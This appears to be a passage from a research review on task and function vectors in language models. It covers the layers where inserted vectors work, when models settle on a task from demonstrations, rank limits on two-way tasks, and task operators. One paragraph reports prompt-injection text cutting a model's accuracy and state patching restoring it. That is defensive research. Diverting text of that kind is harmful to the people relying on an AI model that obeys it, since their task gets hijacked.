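Instructions may also include a format for the answer. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested vectors on eight templates that vary the wording much more than the format, since all of them ask for an open-ended answer. Those vectors worked almost as well on other templates as on their own, with 63.2% on other templates and 66.5% on their own for capitals in base Llama.

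Good accuracy doesn't show which instruction a vector carries either. An online post, *The imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, describes vectors extracted from Llama 3.2 3B for the task of naming the month a given number of months after the one in the query. When the demonstrations covered too few different months, the vectors still tripled zero-shot accuracy, but they made the model name a month adjacent to the query month, regardless of the number. The model's output depended on the query, as we would expect if the vectors carried an instruction, but the instruction was for a different task.

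### The gap between inserting and reading

Across all tasks in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the best insertion layer averaged about 11 of 32 in the Llama models, 13 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 42 in Gemma 2. Where both layers could be determined, the median gap between the best insertion layer and the first layer with a readable answer was 12 layers, and the largest was 26. The abstract reports a gap of more than 20 layers, with the best insertion at layers 2 to 8 and the first readable answers at layers 28 to 32, but those ranges describe four example tasks.

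| Task and model | Best insertion layer (average over templates) | First readable layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, instruction-tuned Llama | 13.8 | 24 | 10.2 |
| Plurals, base Llama | 8.0 | 24 | 16.0 |
| Capital cities, instruction-tuned Llama | 5.2 | 30 | 24.8 |
| Capital cities, base Llama | 6.5 | None | Undefined |

Even with the shorter gap, a vector in these models works best well before the depth at which the answer normally becomes readable. The vector could be an instruction that later layers carry out, but it could also favour a set of answers and need rotating first.

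The gap overstates how many layers the model needs to use the vector, because the vector still works when inserted after the best layer. Suppose a vector scores 88% at layer 5, 80% at layer 16 and 10% at layer 22, and the answer becomes readable at layer 24. The gap from the best layer is 19 layers, but the model can evidently use the vector in the 8 layers from 16 to 24. The latest layer at which the vector still works well would be a better starting point for measuring the gap.

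The layer where the answer becomes readable should also be measured in the steered run. The table gives that layer for prompts without the vector, and steering could make the answer appear earlier or later. Inserting the same vector at several depths would then show whether the answer becomes readable a fixed number of layers after the insertion or always at about the same layer.

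## When does the model itself settle on the task during an ordinary few-shot prompt?

Most of the evidence suggests that Llama models with 7 billion parameters settle on the task in the middle of the network, at about layers 12 to 18 of 32. Task vectors also work best near the start of that range, and they stop working at about the depth where the model begins to form its answer. Other models settle on the task earlier or later. None of the experiments hides the demonstrations until a late layer and then reveals them, so the evidence that a task can arrive too late to be useful is only indirect.

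### Later layers mostly don't return to the demonstrations

When Hendel and colleagues inserted a task vector into a prompt with demonstrations of a different task, the model mostly performed the inserted task. This suggests that the model had already taken the information it needed from the demonstrations by the layer where the vector was inserted.

The demonstrations may still have had some influence. In one pair of tasks, the demonstrations gave the last item of a list, while the vector was for giving the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time. In zero-shot prompts, vectors for the same task scored at least 96% in six of the seven models. This comparison is rough because Hendel and colleagues don't name the model used in the conflict test. They also don't report how often the model wrongly gave the last item, which would show whether the demonstrations caused the errors.

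Variengien and Winsor in effect ran a larger conflict test by copying states from one prompt into another with a different story and question. The model mostly answered the first prompt's question, even though the second prompt still contained its own. Their 15 datasets cover six kinds of problem, including translation, factual recall and code. In one dataset, every prompt ends with "The answer is", so the closing words don't indicate which question to answer.

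Variengien and Winsor also used this method against prompt injection, in which text in the input diverts a model from its task. With such text in the prompt, Pythia 12B answered only 15.5% of questions correctly. When they overwrote the last token's state with one from a single prompt that a person had checked, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The later layers could still attend to the diverting text, but it seems to have had most of its effect before the overwritten layer.

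These experiments don't show how early the model stops depending on the demonstrations. The layer-by-layer translation experiment by Dumas and colleagues gives a better idea, because copied states began to change the output language only at layer 12 of Llama 2 7B. When states were copied at earlier layers, later layers may have read the language from the demonstrations again, or the copied states may not have contained it yet.

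### Hiding the demonstrations from a chosen layer upwards

Hiding the demonstrations is a more direct test. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, did this for translation between English and French. From a chosen layer upwards, they changed the attention scores to

score(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) + m(j)

where q(i) and k(j) are the query and key vectors, and m(j) is −∞ if token *j* belongs to a demonstration and 0 otherwise. A score of −∞ gives an attention weight of zero. The layers below could still read the demonstrations as usual.

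Sia and colleagues moved this cut-off up one layer at a time and measured BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference. When they hid the demonstrations from an early layer onward, BLEU was close to zero, and moving the cut-off up by a layer made little difference. Around the middle layers, BLEU rose steeply, with jumps of more than 20 points. It then levelled off, so access to the demonstrations in the layers above added little or nothing.

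| Model | Layers | Where BLEU levels off | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | About 25 | 78% |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15–20 | 50–67% |
| LLaMA 7B, French to English | 32 | About 14 | 44% |
| LLaMA 7B, English to French | 32 | About 18 | 56% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Sia and colleagues give layers 13 to 15 for the LLaMA models without separating the two directions. The instruction-tuned version levelled off at about the same layers as the base version. The directions may differ because the training data is mostly English. This difference also means that a single model doesn't settle on every task at the same depth.

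The model can skip the demonstrations in the layers above the cut-off, which reduces computation. Sia and colleagues estimate a 45% saving with five demonstrations and a cut-off at layer 14. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If all the sentences are equally long, the demonstrations make up 5/6 of the prompt, so skipping them in 18 of 32 layers saves 5/6 × 18/32, or about 47%.

The levelling-off point doesn't show that the last token alone holds the task. The tokens of the new sentence can also attend to the demonstrations in the lower layers, so the task may be spread over many positions. Each time the model generates another word, its lower layers can attend to the demonstrations again, and the French words it has already written also indicate which language to use. Scoring only the first word would remove the help from those French words.

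#### The new sentence remains necessary

Sia and colleagues also tested whether the upper layers need the prompt at all. In English-to-French translation, they hid the whole prompt, including the sentence to translate, from a chosen layer upwards, and left only the words the model had already generated. In all the models, the cut-off had to be much higher than when they hid only the demonstrations, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never came close to their normal performance.

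So the model continues to read the query after it has finished with the demonstrations, as Hendel and colleagues' division into two stages requires. In Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic example, by contrast, replacing any token's state had little effect after about the middle of the model. Translation may require more reading in later layers because each new word depends on a different part of the source sentence.

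Sia and colleagues also switched off all the attention heads in one layer at a time. In LLaMA 7B, this damaged English-to-French translation most at layers 15 to 18 and had little effect from about layer 20. In GPT-Neo, layers 10 to 15 mattered most. GPT-Neo still benefited from attending to the demonstrations up to about layer 25, so several layers above 15 probably attend to them, and the model can do without any one of these layers. In BLOOM, single layers mattered up to about layer 26, well after the demonstrations had become unnecessary. Heads in those later layers may still have been attending to the sentence to translate.

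#### Instructions can still help after the demonstrations are hidden

Sia and colleagues compared two ways of hiding parts of a translation prompt, which gives some evidence about task information in later layers. The prompt contained an instruction to translate and demonstrations. Above a cut-off layer, they hid either the demonstrations alone or the instruction as well. GPT-Neo and BLOOM reached their normal performance at an earlier cut-off when the instruction remained visible.

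The lower layers had the same information in both cases, so the improvement must come from layers above the cut-off attending to the instruction. At that depth, the models could still use task information that they hadn't fully processed. But with the instruction and no demonstrations, both models scored close to zero BLEU. The upper layers may have been completing a task that the lower layers had already partly identified, which could be easier than starting from nothing.

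### From the demonstrations' answers to the last token

In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how task information reaches the last token, mainly in LLaMA 7B. One of their prompts was "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is". They call the states over "Beijing" and "Tokyo" local task vectors because each contains information about one demonstration. They call the state over the last "is", which is the usual task vector, the global task vector.

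They copied the two kinds of vector into different prompts:

1. For local vectors, the new prompt had the same number of demonstrations but different inputs and random answers. They overwrote the state over each answer.
2. For the global vector, the new prompt had only a query. They overwrote the state at its last token.

On the capital cities task, copying local vectors worked best at layers 6 to 10, and copying the global vector worked best at layers 12 to 15. This order is consistent with each demonstration's information first collecting over its answer and then moving to the last token. Local vectors reached at most 80% accuracy, compared with 83% for a global vector from one prompt, 92% for one averaged over many prompts, and 86% with four real demonstrations.

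Zheng and colleagues propose that the local vectors become more alike in later layers and merge into the global vector. Their evidence is mostly the order of the layers and a measure of which attention links matter most for the answer. At layer 14, the strongest links ran from the demonstrations' answers to the last token.

One of their results fits less well with this idea. They also averaged the local vectors within a prompt and inserted the average at every answer. If the vectors had become nearly identical, this should have done little harm, but accuracy on capital cities fell to zero. On a task whose only answers are 0 and 1, where they say the vectors don't merge, the same averaging preserved the full 66% accuracy that separate local vectors had reached.

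The average may fail on capital cities because each local vector also contains its own answer, and a blend of "Beijing" and "Tokyo" isn't a normal state for the model. If so, the task information could still merge at the last token, where attention heads might copy only what the vectors share. A better test of the proposal would remove the part of each local vector that represents the answer word, then measure how similar the vectors are at each layer.

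#### When the details of a demonstration stop mattering

In the task with the answers 0 and 1, the model should answer 1 if a string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise, so "monkeys" gives 1 and "cat" gives 0. Zheng and colleagues looked in the answer states for the directions that encode the length of each demonstration's string, and removed those directions one layer at a time.

Removing this information in early layers hurt performance badly, but from about layer 13 it made little difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the states over the answers by then contain a more abstract form of the rule. Alternatively, later layers may no longer use those states much, which would fit the levelling-off that Sia and colleagues found at similar depths. Erasing the answer states completely at layer 13 would distinguish between these explanations, because performance should still drop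 sharply if later layers use them.

The process also depends on how many demonstrations the task requires. For capital cities, Zheng and colleagues could erase the states over some answers with little effect, as long as at least one remained, and a single demonstration was enough for 68% accuracy. For string length, accuracy fell gradually as they erased more answers. One demonstration gave 37% accuracy and eight gave 79%, so the model has to combine several examples to find the boundary.

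### How the task changes form in late layers

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation for why the task is easiest to find in the middle layers. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on three kinds of sequence. In the first, each task is a loaded die with its own probabilities. In the second, each task sets the probability of the next symbol given the current one. In the third, each task is a linear equation that the model has to infer from examples.

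After a long context, the state at a middle layer is close to a simple sum:

h ≈ average state + task vector + vector for the current token

When the context is short and the task still uncertain, the task vector in this sum is a weighted average of the vectors for the possible tasks. The weights are close to the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to those tasks, and in the small models they stayed close as the context grew. For example, if tasks A and B are equally likely at first and the symbols so far are four times as likely under A, the weight on A should be about 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

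The task vectors also affected the output. Replacing the weights with random ones moved the models' predictions towards the mixture of tasks that the new weights represent. In the model of symbol sequences, for example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and expected predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

#### Why a late state can contain the task but no task vector

In the last layers, the simple sum no longer fits well. The experiments measured what share of the variation explained by the task and the current token depends on the particular combination of the two, which would be zero if the sum fit perfectly. In the six-layer model of symbol sequences, this share was 2% at layer 2, 13% at layer 3, 42% at layer 4 and 51% at layer 5, counting layers from 0.

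For example, suppose a model does one of two tasks, giving the opposite of a word or repeating it, and the query is "hot" or "cold". We look at one number in the model's state. In the middle layer, the task contributes 2 or −2 and the query contributes 1 or −1. In the late layer, the number is 1 if the model is about to write "hot" and −1 if it is about to write "cold".

| Layer and task | Query "hot" | Query "cold" | Average |
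|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, opposite | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle, repeat | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Late, opposite | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late, repeat | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Averaging over queries gives a task vector in the middle layer, where the two tasks have different averages, but not in the late layer, where both averages are zero. The late state still contains the task in a sense, because anyone who knows that the query was "hot" can tell from the answer which task the model did.

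This could explain why late states give poor task vectors when averaged, since averaging removes much of what the model computed for each query. The paper describes its account of the last layers as tentative and does not establish exactly how they re-encode the task.

#### Three stages

In the same experiments, a model's layers fall into three stages that differ in how they treat familiar and new tasks. The early layers use the same statistics for both. In the middle layers, the directions that matter for familiar tasks are separate from those that matter for new ones, but this separation disappears in the last layers.

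Part of the evidence comes from suppressing the directions that matter for new tasks and measuring the effect on familiar ones. In the model of symbol sequences, suppressing them at layers 1 to 4 reduced the benefit that familiar tasks normally got from context by only 5 to 17%. At layer 5, the last one, the reduction was about 113%, so predictions were worse than without the context. The method subtracts more than the whole component along these directions, so the percentages probably overstate the effect of removing that component alone.

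The depth of the middle stage can vary. When each symbol depended on the previous three instead of only the last one, the best layer was one layer deeper, presumably because the model needs more computation to summarise such a context.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* also found that the depth at which a usable task vector forms depends on the model and its training. In a three-layer transformer that learned linear equations from examples, states for different tasks began to form separate clusters after the second layer. In deeper models, the task seemed to be spread over several layers, and vectors from any one layer worked less well. Adding a second training objective, which rewards the model for doing the task with an inserted vector and no examples, produced strong task vectors at a location chosen in advance.

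### Twelve pretrained models

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* also looked for the middle stage in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts had 20 demonstrations of word tasks such as antonyms and English-to-French translation. At each layer, the researchers measured how much of the variation between states lay along the directions of 12 task vectors.

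This share peaked at 41 to 71% of the model's depth, depending on the model, and then fell towards the output. The peak came earliest in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 13 of 32, and latest in Qwen2.5 7B, at layer 20 of 28. Gemma 3 4B also peaked near the middle, but its states for ordinary prose lay partly along the same directions, so its result is weaker evidence.

The number of demonstrations also mattered. The researchers used the state at each model's best layer to try to identify which of five tasks the prompt demonstrated. They were right 18 to 32% of the time after one demonstration, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and at least 97% of the time after four. So even a layer deep enough to represent the task can contain little information about it if the prompt has too few examples.

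However, a model may not be able to do a task even when the task can be identified from its state. With 20 demonstrations, the task was identifiable every time, but median accuracy over the 12 tasks was only 17% in Llama 3.1 8B and 8% in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B did far better in Yang and colleagues' tests with only eight demonstrations. This gap suggests that the scoring may have missed correct answers, perhaps because the first token didn't match, but the tasks also differ. The experiments on word tasks didn't change any states, so they show where the task is easiest to identify but not which layers use it.

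### How well the timetable matches the insertion window

We can put results from several experiments on 7-billion-parameter Llama models in order. The models all have 32 layers, but they aren't all the same version, and the tasks range from single words to whole sentences.

| What happens | Layers | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the states over the demonstrations' answers works best | 6–10 | Zheng and colleagues, capital cities |
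| Copying the last token's state works best | 12–15 | Zheng and colleagues, capital cities |
| Copying the last token's state changes the language but keeps the query | 12–16 | Dumas and colleagues, word translation |
| Hiding the demonstrations starts to cost little | About 14 or 18 | Sia and colleagues, sentence translation |
| Copying the last token's state brings along the other prompt's answer | 17 and above | Dumas and colleagues, word translation |

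The layers where task vectors work closely match this progression, starting once the task has reached the last token and ending when the answer begins to replace the task there. We should expect this match, because a task vector is the model's own state at some layer of a few-shot prompt. The match is therefore better evidence of what a state contains at each layer than of which layers can use a task.

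Function vectors are a better test because they contain the same information wherever we insert them. They work at about one third of the model's depth, earlier than most of the points at which models stop needing the demonstrations. This is possible because the vector already represents the task, so the model doesn't have to read the demonstrations first. The layer at which the model starts to identify the task from demonstrations therefore doesn't limit how early a function vector can work.

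The point at which the model normally finishes applying the task could set an upper limit on the layers where an inserted task works, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, the task is most visible at layer 13, and the hidden states begin to align with the answer labels at about layers 18 to 20. The model may normally have finished applying the task by then, but Yang and colleagues' learned vectors still work at later layers, at least on average over their datasets.

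GPT-Neo would be a useful model for testing how late a function vector can be inserted and still work, because it benefits from the demonstrations until about layer 25 of 32. If the limit in each model depends on when that model settles on the task, function vectors should work at later layers in GPT-Neo than in LLaMA 7B, which also has 32 layers.

We could also reverse the experiment of Sia and colleagues by hiding the demonstrations from the *lower* layers and letting the model attend to them only from a chosen layer upwards. If LLaMA 7B could still translate when this began at layer 20, its upper layers would be able to both collect and use a task. If it failed, the task might have arrived too late for the remaining layers to use, or the heads that normally collect it might be in the lower layers. Adding a function vector at layer 20 of the same prompt would supply the task without those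 heads. If the model still couldn't translate, even with the vector scaled to suit that depth, the more likely explanation would be that the remaining layers can't use the task.

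## Which tasks cannot be triggered by one vector at any layer?

The best candidates are tasks that apply a mapping in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, and tasks with long answers that depend on the whole query, such as reversing a sequence. Extracted vectors usually do badly on these tasks even at their best layer, but a different vector at the same layer might work.

A low score at one layer might only mean that the layer was a poor choice, so researchers have to try every layer before concluding that a vector fails at all of them. They also have to check that the model can do the task from demonstrations. The failure could also be due to the model rather than the task, since Da Silva and colleagues found models in which no layer worked well even for simple word tasks.

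### A vector that acts as a single demonstration

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector works like one demonstration, made by blending the demonstrations in the original prompt. They derive a limit from this idea in a simplified transformer that learns linear tasks. Each task is a matrix W, and each demonstration is an input x with its output y = Wx. In the simplest case, the model estimates the matrix as

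W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and multiplies the query by W′.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Each term yxᵀ has rank one, because it turns any input into a multiple of y. Adding terms from different demonstrations can raise the rank.

Suppose (1, 0) stands for a lower-case letter and (0, 1) for an upper-case one, and the task is to swap them. The demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0).

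| What the model uses | Estimated matrix | Rank | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demonstrations separately | Rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| One blend, (1, 1) → (1, 1) | Rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

With both demonstrations, the estimate is exactly the swap. The blend first adds the two inputs together and the two outputs together, which loses the pairing between inputs and outputs. The model then gives an equal mixture of the two cases for any letter.

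No other blend would work either. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix W can turn x into y and y back into x only if y = x or y = −x. Both x and y are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line and y = cx for some number c. Applying W to y then gives x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1.

The derivation depends on strong assumptions. The simplified transformer has no MLPs and no softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1), the tasks are random linear maps, and Dong and colleagues restrict the form of the attention matrices. Their theorems describe parameter values at which training could stop but don't prove that training reaches them, although the parameters of small trained models looked similar.

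Taken literally, the limit would also rule out many tasks that task vectors do well. A rank-one matrix sends "France" and "Peru" to multiples of the same vector, so it can't produce both "Paris" and "Lima". Dong and colleagues tested task vectors in the simplified model only on tasks whose true matrix had rank one. A pretrained language model has already learned the capitals, and the vector may only have to select that knowledge. So the rank of the task can't determine whether a vector works in such a model.

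### Two-way tasks in real language models

Dong and colleagues tested their prediction on what they call bijection tasks, which mix a mapping with its reverse in one prompt, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table shows LLaMA 7B's accuracy with ten demonstrations and with a task vector extracted from a ten-demonstration prompt.

| Task | One way, task vector | Reverse, task vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, task vector |
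|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |

Each direction works well alone, but accuracy falls sharply when a single vector has to cover both. Dong and colleagues report accuracy at the best single layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy was also lower in larger models. With a task vector, LLaMA 13B averaged 51% on these two-way tasks, compared with 85% on one-way grammar tasks, and Pythia 12B averaged 42% compared with 83%.

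The demonstrations also work less well for some two-way tasks, so part of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves. Changing case is the clearest example of a failure specific to the vector, because the demonstrations give 100% accuracy. The vector led the model to the right letter, but often in the wrong case.

Ambiguity could explain these failures more simply than a limit on rank. A single demonstration such as "a → A" doesn't tell the model what to do with "B". In LLaMA 13B, accuracy on the two-way tasks was only 45% with one real demonstration and 67% with four. If a task vector carries about as much information as one demonstration, it will leave the same ambiguity, whatever its rank.

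The dummy query could also be responsible. The model has probably encoded that the dummy query "D" is upper-case by the layer the vector comes from, so the state may represent "make it lower-case" rather than "switch the case". Such a vector would work only on upper-case queries, so it would be right about half the time. Sorting the errors by the case of the dummy query would test this. Averaging vectors from many prompts might not help, because it could blend "make it lower-case" with "make it upper-case".

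Antonyms are an exception, scoring 73% with the task vector and 83% with demonstrations. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating antonyms as the case y = −x. Another possibility is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for "hot" and "cold", so the model never has to determine a direction. The same should be true of "switch the case", but ordinary text probably contains far fewer examples of that task.

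### Tasks with several parts

Composite tasks may need different information at different points in the answer. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested task vectors in Llama 3 8B on 3,096 few-shot tasks built from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. The vectors worked best at about layer 15 of 32, but their performance depended heavily on the type of task. Complex tasks relied on several vectors, each for one part of the task.

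Suppose a model has to answer "Language: French. Sentiment: positive". At the last prompt token, it only has to predict the start of this answer. It may not represent the sentiment task until it has written "Sentiment:", so a vector taken from the last prompt token could lack that information at every layer. Testing every layer at that token would then not reveal that the vector was taken from the wrong position.

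However, a task with two parts sometimes needs only one insertion. Yang and colleagues trained one vector for each of two tasks at the middle layer, added the vectors together and tested the sum on a third task. The sum did considerably better than demonstrations. One vector can therefore sometimes hold two pieces of task information, at least when the answers to the three tasks are related in the right way.

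### When a different vector succeeds

Testing extracted vectors across layers can't show what other vectors would do. Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, compared three methods in GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers. The first was an extracted task vector, tried at every layer, and the second was a learned vector for each task. The third was a small trained network that adds an update computed from the query's state and a summary of the demonstrations. The last two methods act at layer 18.

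| Task | Extracted vector | Learned vector | Query-dependent update | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to "-ing" form | At most 10% | 57% | 83% | 82% |
| "-ing" form to present | At most 10% | 82% | 89% | 66% |
| Past to present | At most 10% | 62% | 89% | 18% |
| Antonyms | At most 10% | 42% | 30% | 70% |

The extracted vectors failed at every layer on all four tasks, but a single learned vector did much better. So a vector can fail at every layer because of how researchers made it, even when the layers above could use a different vector. Trained methods can also outperform demonstrations. On the past-to-present task, the learned vector scored 62% and ten demonstrations scored 18%, but training used many more examples than the prompt contained.

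Jhingran attributes the weakness of fixed vectors to the rank limit and describes one-way tasks such as present to past as bijections. But Dong and colleagues use "bijection" for prompts that mix both directions, and their one-way vectors reached 91% on present to past in LLaMA 7B. GPT-2 large is much smaller and older than LLaMA 7B, which could explain the difference better than the type of task.

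Jhingran also concludes that a trained update can capture productive rules from the prompt but not arbitrary pairs such as antonyms. When antonyms were the only task, doubling both the width of the network and the amount of training raised accuracy only from 35% to 36%. The conclusion may not extend to larger models, since task vectors work well on antonyms in LLaMA 7B.

Even the query-dependent update did worse in late layers. On the "-ing" task, accuracy was 86% at layer 12, 88% at layer 18, 80% at layer 24 and 57% at layer 30. Layer 12 did almost as well as layer 18, and 57% at layer 30 is far from complete failure, although Jhingran calls the middle the only viable place to insert the update.

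### What demonstrations do to an attention head

The effect of demonstrations on an attention head depends on the query, which may explain why a fixed vector sometimes can't replace them. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for this effect and use it to build a replacement for the demonstrations.

A head gives each position *i* a score s(i), which it turns into an attention weight:

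A(i) = exp(s(i)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(s(i)) over all positions the head can attend to. If v(i) is the value vector at position *i*, the head's output before its output matrix is

u = Σ A(i) · v(i)

Now split the sum into the demonstrations and everything else. Let Z′ be the part of Z that comes from everything else, and let u′ be the output the head would have if it ignored the demonstrations. Removing them leaves the other scores unchanged but divides by Z′ instead of Z, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of Z/Z′. The contribution of the other positions to the original output is therefore (Z′/Z) · u′, which gives

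u = w · u′ + b

Here w = Z′/Z is the share of attention on everything except the demonstrations, and b is the sum of A(i) · v(i) over the demonstrations.

For example, suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the demonstrations, so w = 0.4, and b = 3. (Real heads have vectors here, but single numbers are enough to show the idea.)

| Query | Output without demonstrations, u′ | Output with them, 0.4u′ + 3 | Change |
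|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4.2 | +1.2 |
| Second | 7 | 5.8 | −1.2 |

The demonstrations raise the output for one query and lower it for the other. The average change is zero, so a fixed vector made from that average would do nothing. Scaling the current output by 0.4 and then adding 3 gives the right result for both queries.

The formula is exact for any one prompt, but w and b can differ between queries. Xiong and colleagues approximate them with averages over up to 32 prompts, which they call a task operator. In a zero-shot run, each head in every layer multiplies its output by the stored w and adds the stored b. The method stores one set of values for each fixed token in the prompt template, one for the query's content, and one for the tokens the model generates.

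### Task operators on simple and difficult tasks

Xiong and colleagues compared their method with task vectors and function vectors in four models, using eight demonstrations. The results below are for Qwen3 8B. The last three tasks are school maths problems, harder maths problems and graduate-level science questions.

| Task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
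|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Upper case | 0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Deduplicate | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH500 | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21.2% | 22.7% | 19.7% | 33.3% | 34.9% |

All three methods do well on the upper-case task. For sequence reversal and the harder maths problems, the task operator recovers most of the benefit of the demonstrations, while both kinds of vector recover much less.

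Whether one vector can trigger a task depends on the model as well as the task. For removing duplicates, a function vector reached 57.0% in Qwen3 8B but only 2.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, where demonstrations gave 37.5%. One vector can therefore trigger this task in at least one model. The results also vary with the choice of demonstrations. In Qwen3 4B, the task operator averaged 26.9% over ten samples, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, and the function vector averaged 16.6%.

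On reasoning tasks, a vector may raise accuracy above zero-shot without carrying a way of reasoning. Qwen3 8B already solves 58.8% of the GSM8K problems without demonstrations, and the demonstrations may partly teach it how to set out an answer. When demonstrations helped little, the task operator didn't help. On MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.6% without demonstrations, 28.8% with them and 25.4% with the task operator.

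#### Which layers and positions matter

The task operator also changes far more of the model than a single vector does. In Llama 3.1 8B, b alone has about 131,000 numbers for each position (4,096 in each of 32 layers). The operator's advantage could therefore come from acting in more places as well as from the scaling.

To see which places matter, Xiong and colleagues switched off the operator at one layer and token at a time and measured how much of its benefit disappeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important places depended on the task:

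- For upper case, they were mostly template tokens in certain layers.
- For reversing, they were spread over the template, the query's content and some output tokens.
- For removing duplicates, they were mainly output tokens in the middle layers.

This pattern helps explain why a vector inserted at the end of the prompt is enough for upper case but not for reversing. Further tests in Qwen3 4B support this explanation. When the operator was applied only at template tokens, translation stayed at 67.2%, but reversing fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. Most of the operator's advantage over fixed vectors on reversing therefore came from acting at more positions.

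In the same model, Xiong and colleagues tested scaling and adding separately at the template tokens. With either one alone, accuracy was zero on all five word and sequence tasks, even after they recalculated the values to suit each version. They conclude that the heads need both operations.

A function vector is also added, and it reached 94.5% on upper case in this model, so the failure of adding alone doesn't show that an added vector can't trigger these tasks. Xiong and colleagues' addition-only version changes every head in every layer, so small errors in early layers could build up. Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added copies of a function vector at every fourth layer. Testing scaling and adding at one well-chosen layer would show whether scaling is needed even without the side effects of changing so many heads.

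### High accuracy from a vector for the wrong task

A layer sweep can also make a failed vector look successful. For example, with demonstrations from only September to December, the vectors mentioned earlier for shifting a month by a fixed number raised average zero-shot accuracy from 8% to 26%. But the model nearly always named a month next to the one in the query.

This is not visible in the average, which covers all 12 shifts. For a shift of 1 or 11 months, a neighbouring month can be the right answer. If the vectors worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 25%, close to the reported figure.

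A better measure is how often the model gives the intended month minus how often it gives a neighbouring month, excluding shifts where the two are easy to confuse. This score was +0.35 with demonstrations from all 12 months and −0.94 with only September to December. Vectors made from too few months never got a positive score across 672 settings of layer and strength. A sweep of average accuracy could therefore show a layer window for these vectors even though they don't trigger the intended task at any layer.

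Checking that the model can do the task from demonstrations wouldn't have revealed the problem, because with fewer months the model did better on its weakest shift while the vectors got worse. So a sweep needs demonstrations with varied inputs and scores for both the right task and the most likely wrong one.

### The same concept in another format

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a vector does nothing when it has a strong effect in the wrong format. Opielka and colleagues tested this with prompts that mixed antonyms with English-to-French translation. When one such prompt ended with "salty →", Llama 3.1 70B tended to begin the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added antonym vectors from three kinds of prompt.

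| Source of the antonym function vector | Largest effect on the next token |
|---|---|
| Open-ended English questions | "sweet" rises by 56 percentage points |
| Open-ended French questions | The beginnings of French antonyms rise by 31 and 27 points |
| Multiple-choice English questions | An opening bracket rises by 53 points |

If a layer sweep counted only "sweet" as correct, the third vector might appear to fail at every layer, even though it changes the output a lot by making the model start a multiple-choice answer. Before concluding that a task can't be triggered at any layer, researchers should test the vector in the format it came from and check what the model produces when it doesn't give the right answer.

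In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different concepts in the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for the same concept in different formats were nearly orthogonal. Function vectors may therefore mostly represent the format, and a sweep could partly measure where the model can use the format.

Opielka and colleagues also built concept vectors from heads whose outputs are similar when prompts share a concept, even if the prompts' formats differ. Inserting these vectors raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points for the three sources. However, the concept vectors had little effect on zero-shot prompts, and their gains were generally smaller than those of function vectors in a matching format.

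The two sets of heads are in similar layers, but in Llama 3.1 70B the 20 highest-scoring heads of each kind did not overlap. Two vectors from the same depth can therefore carry different information, so a shared source depth wouldn't by itself predict the same layer window.
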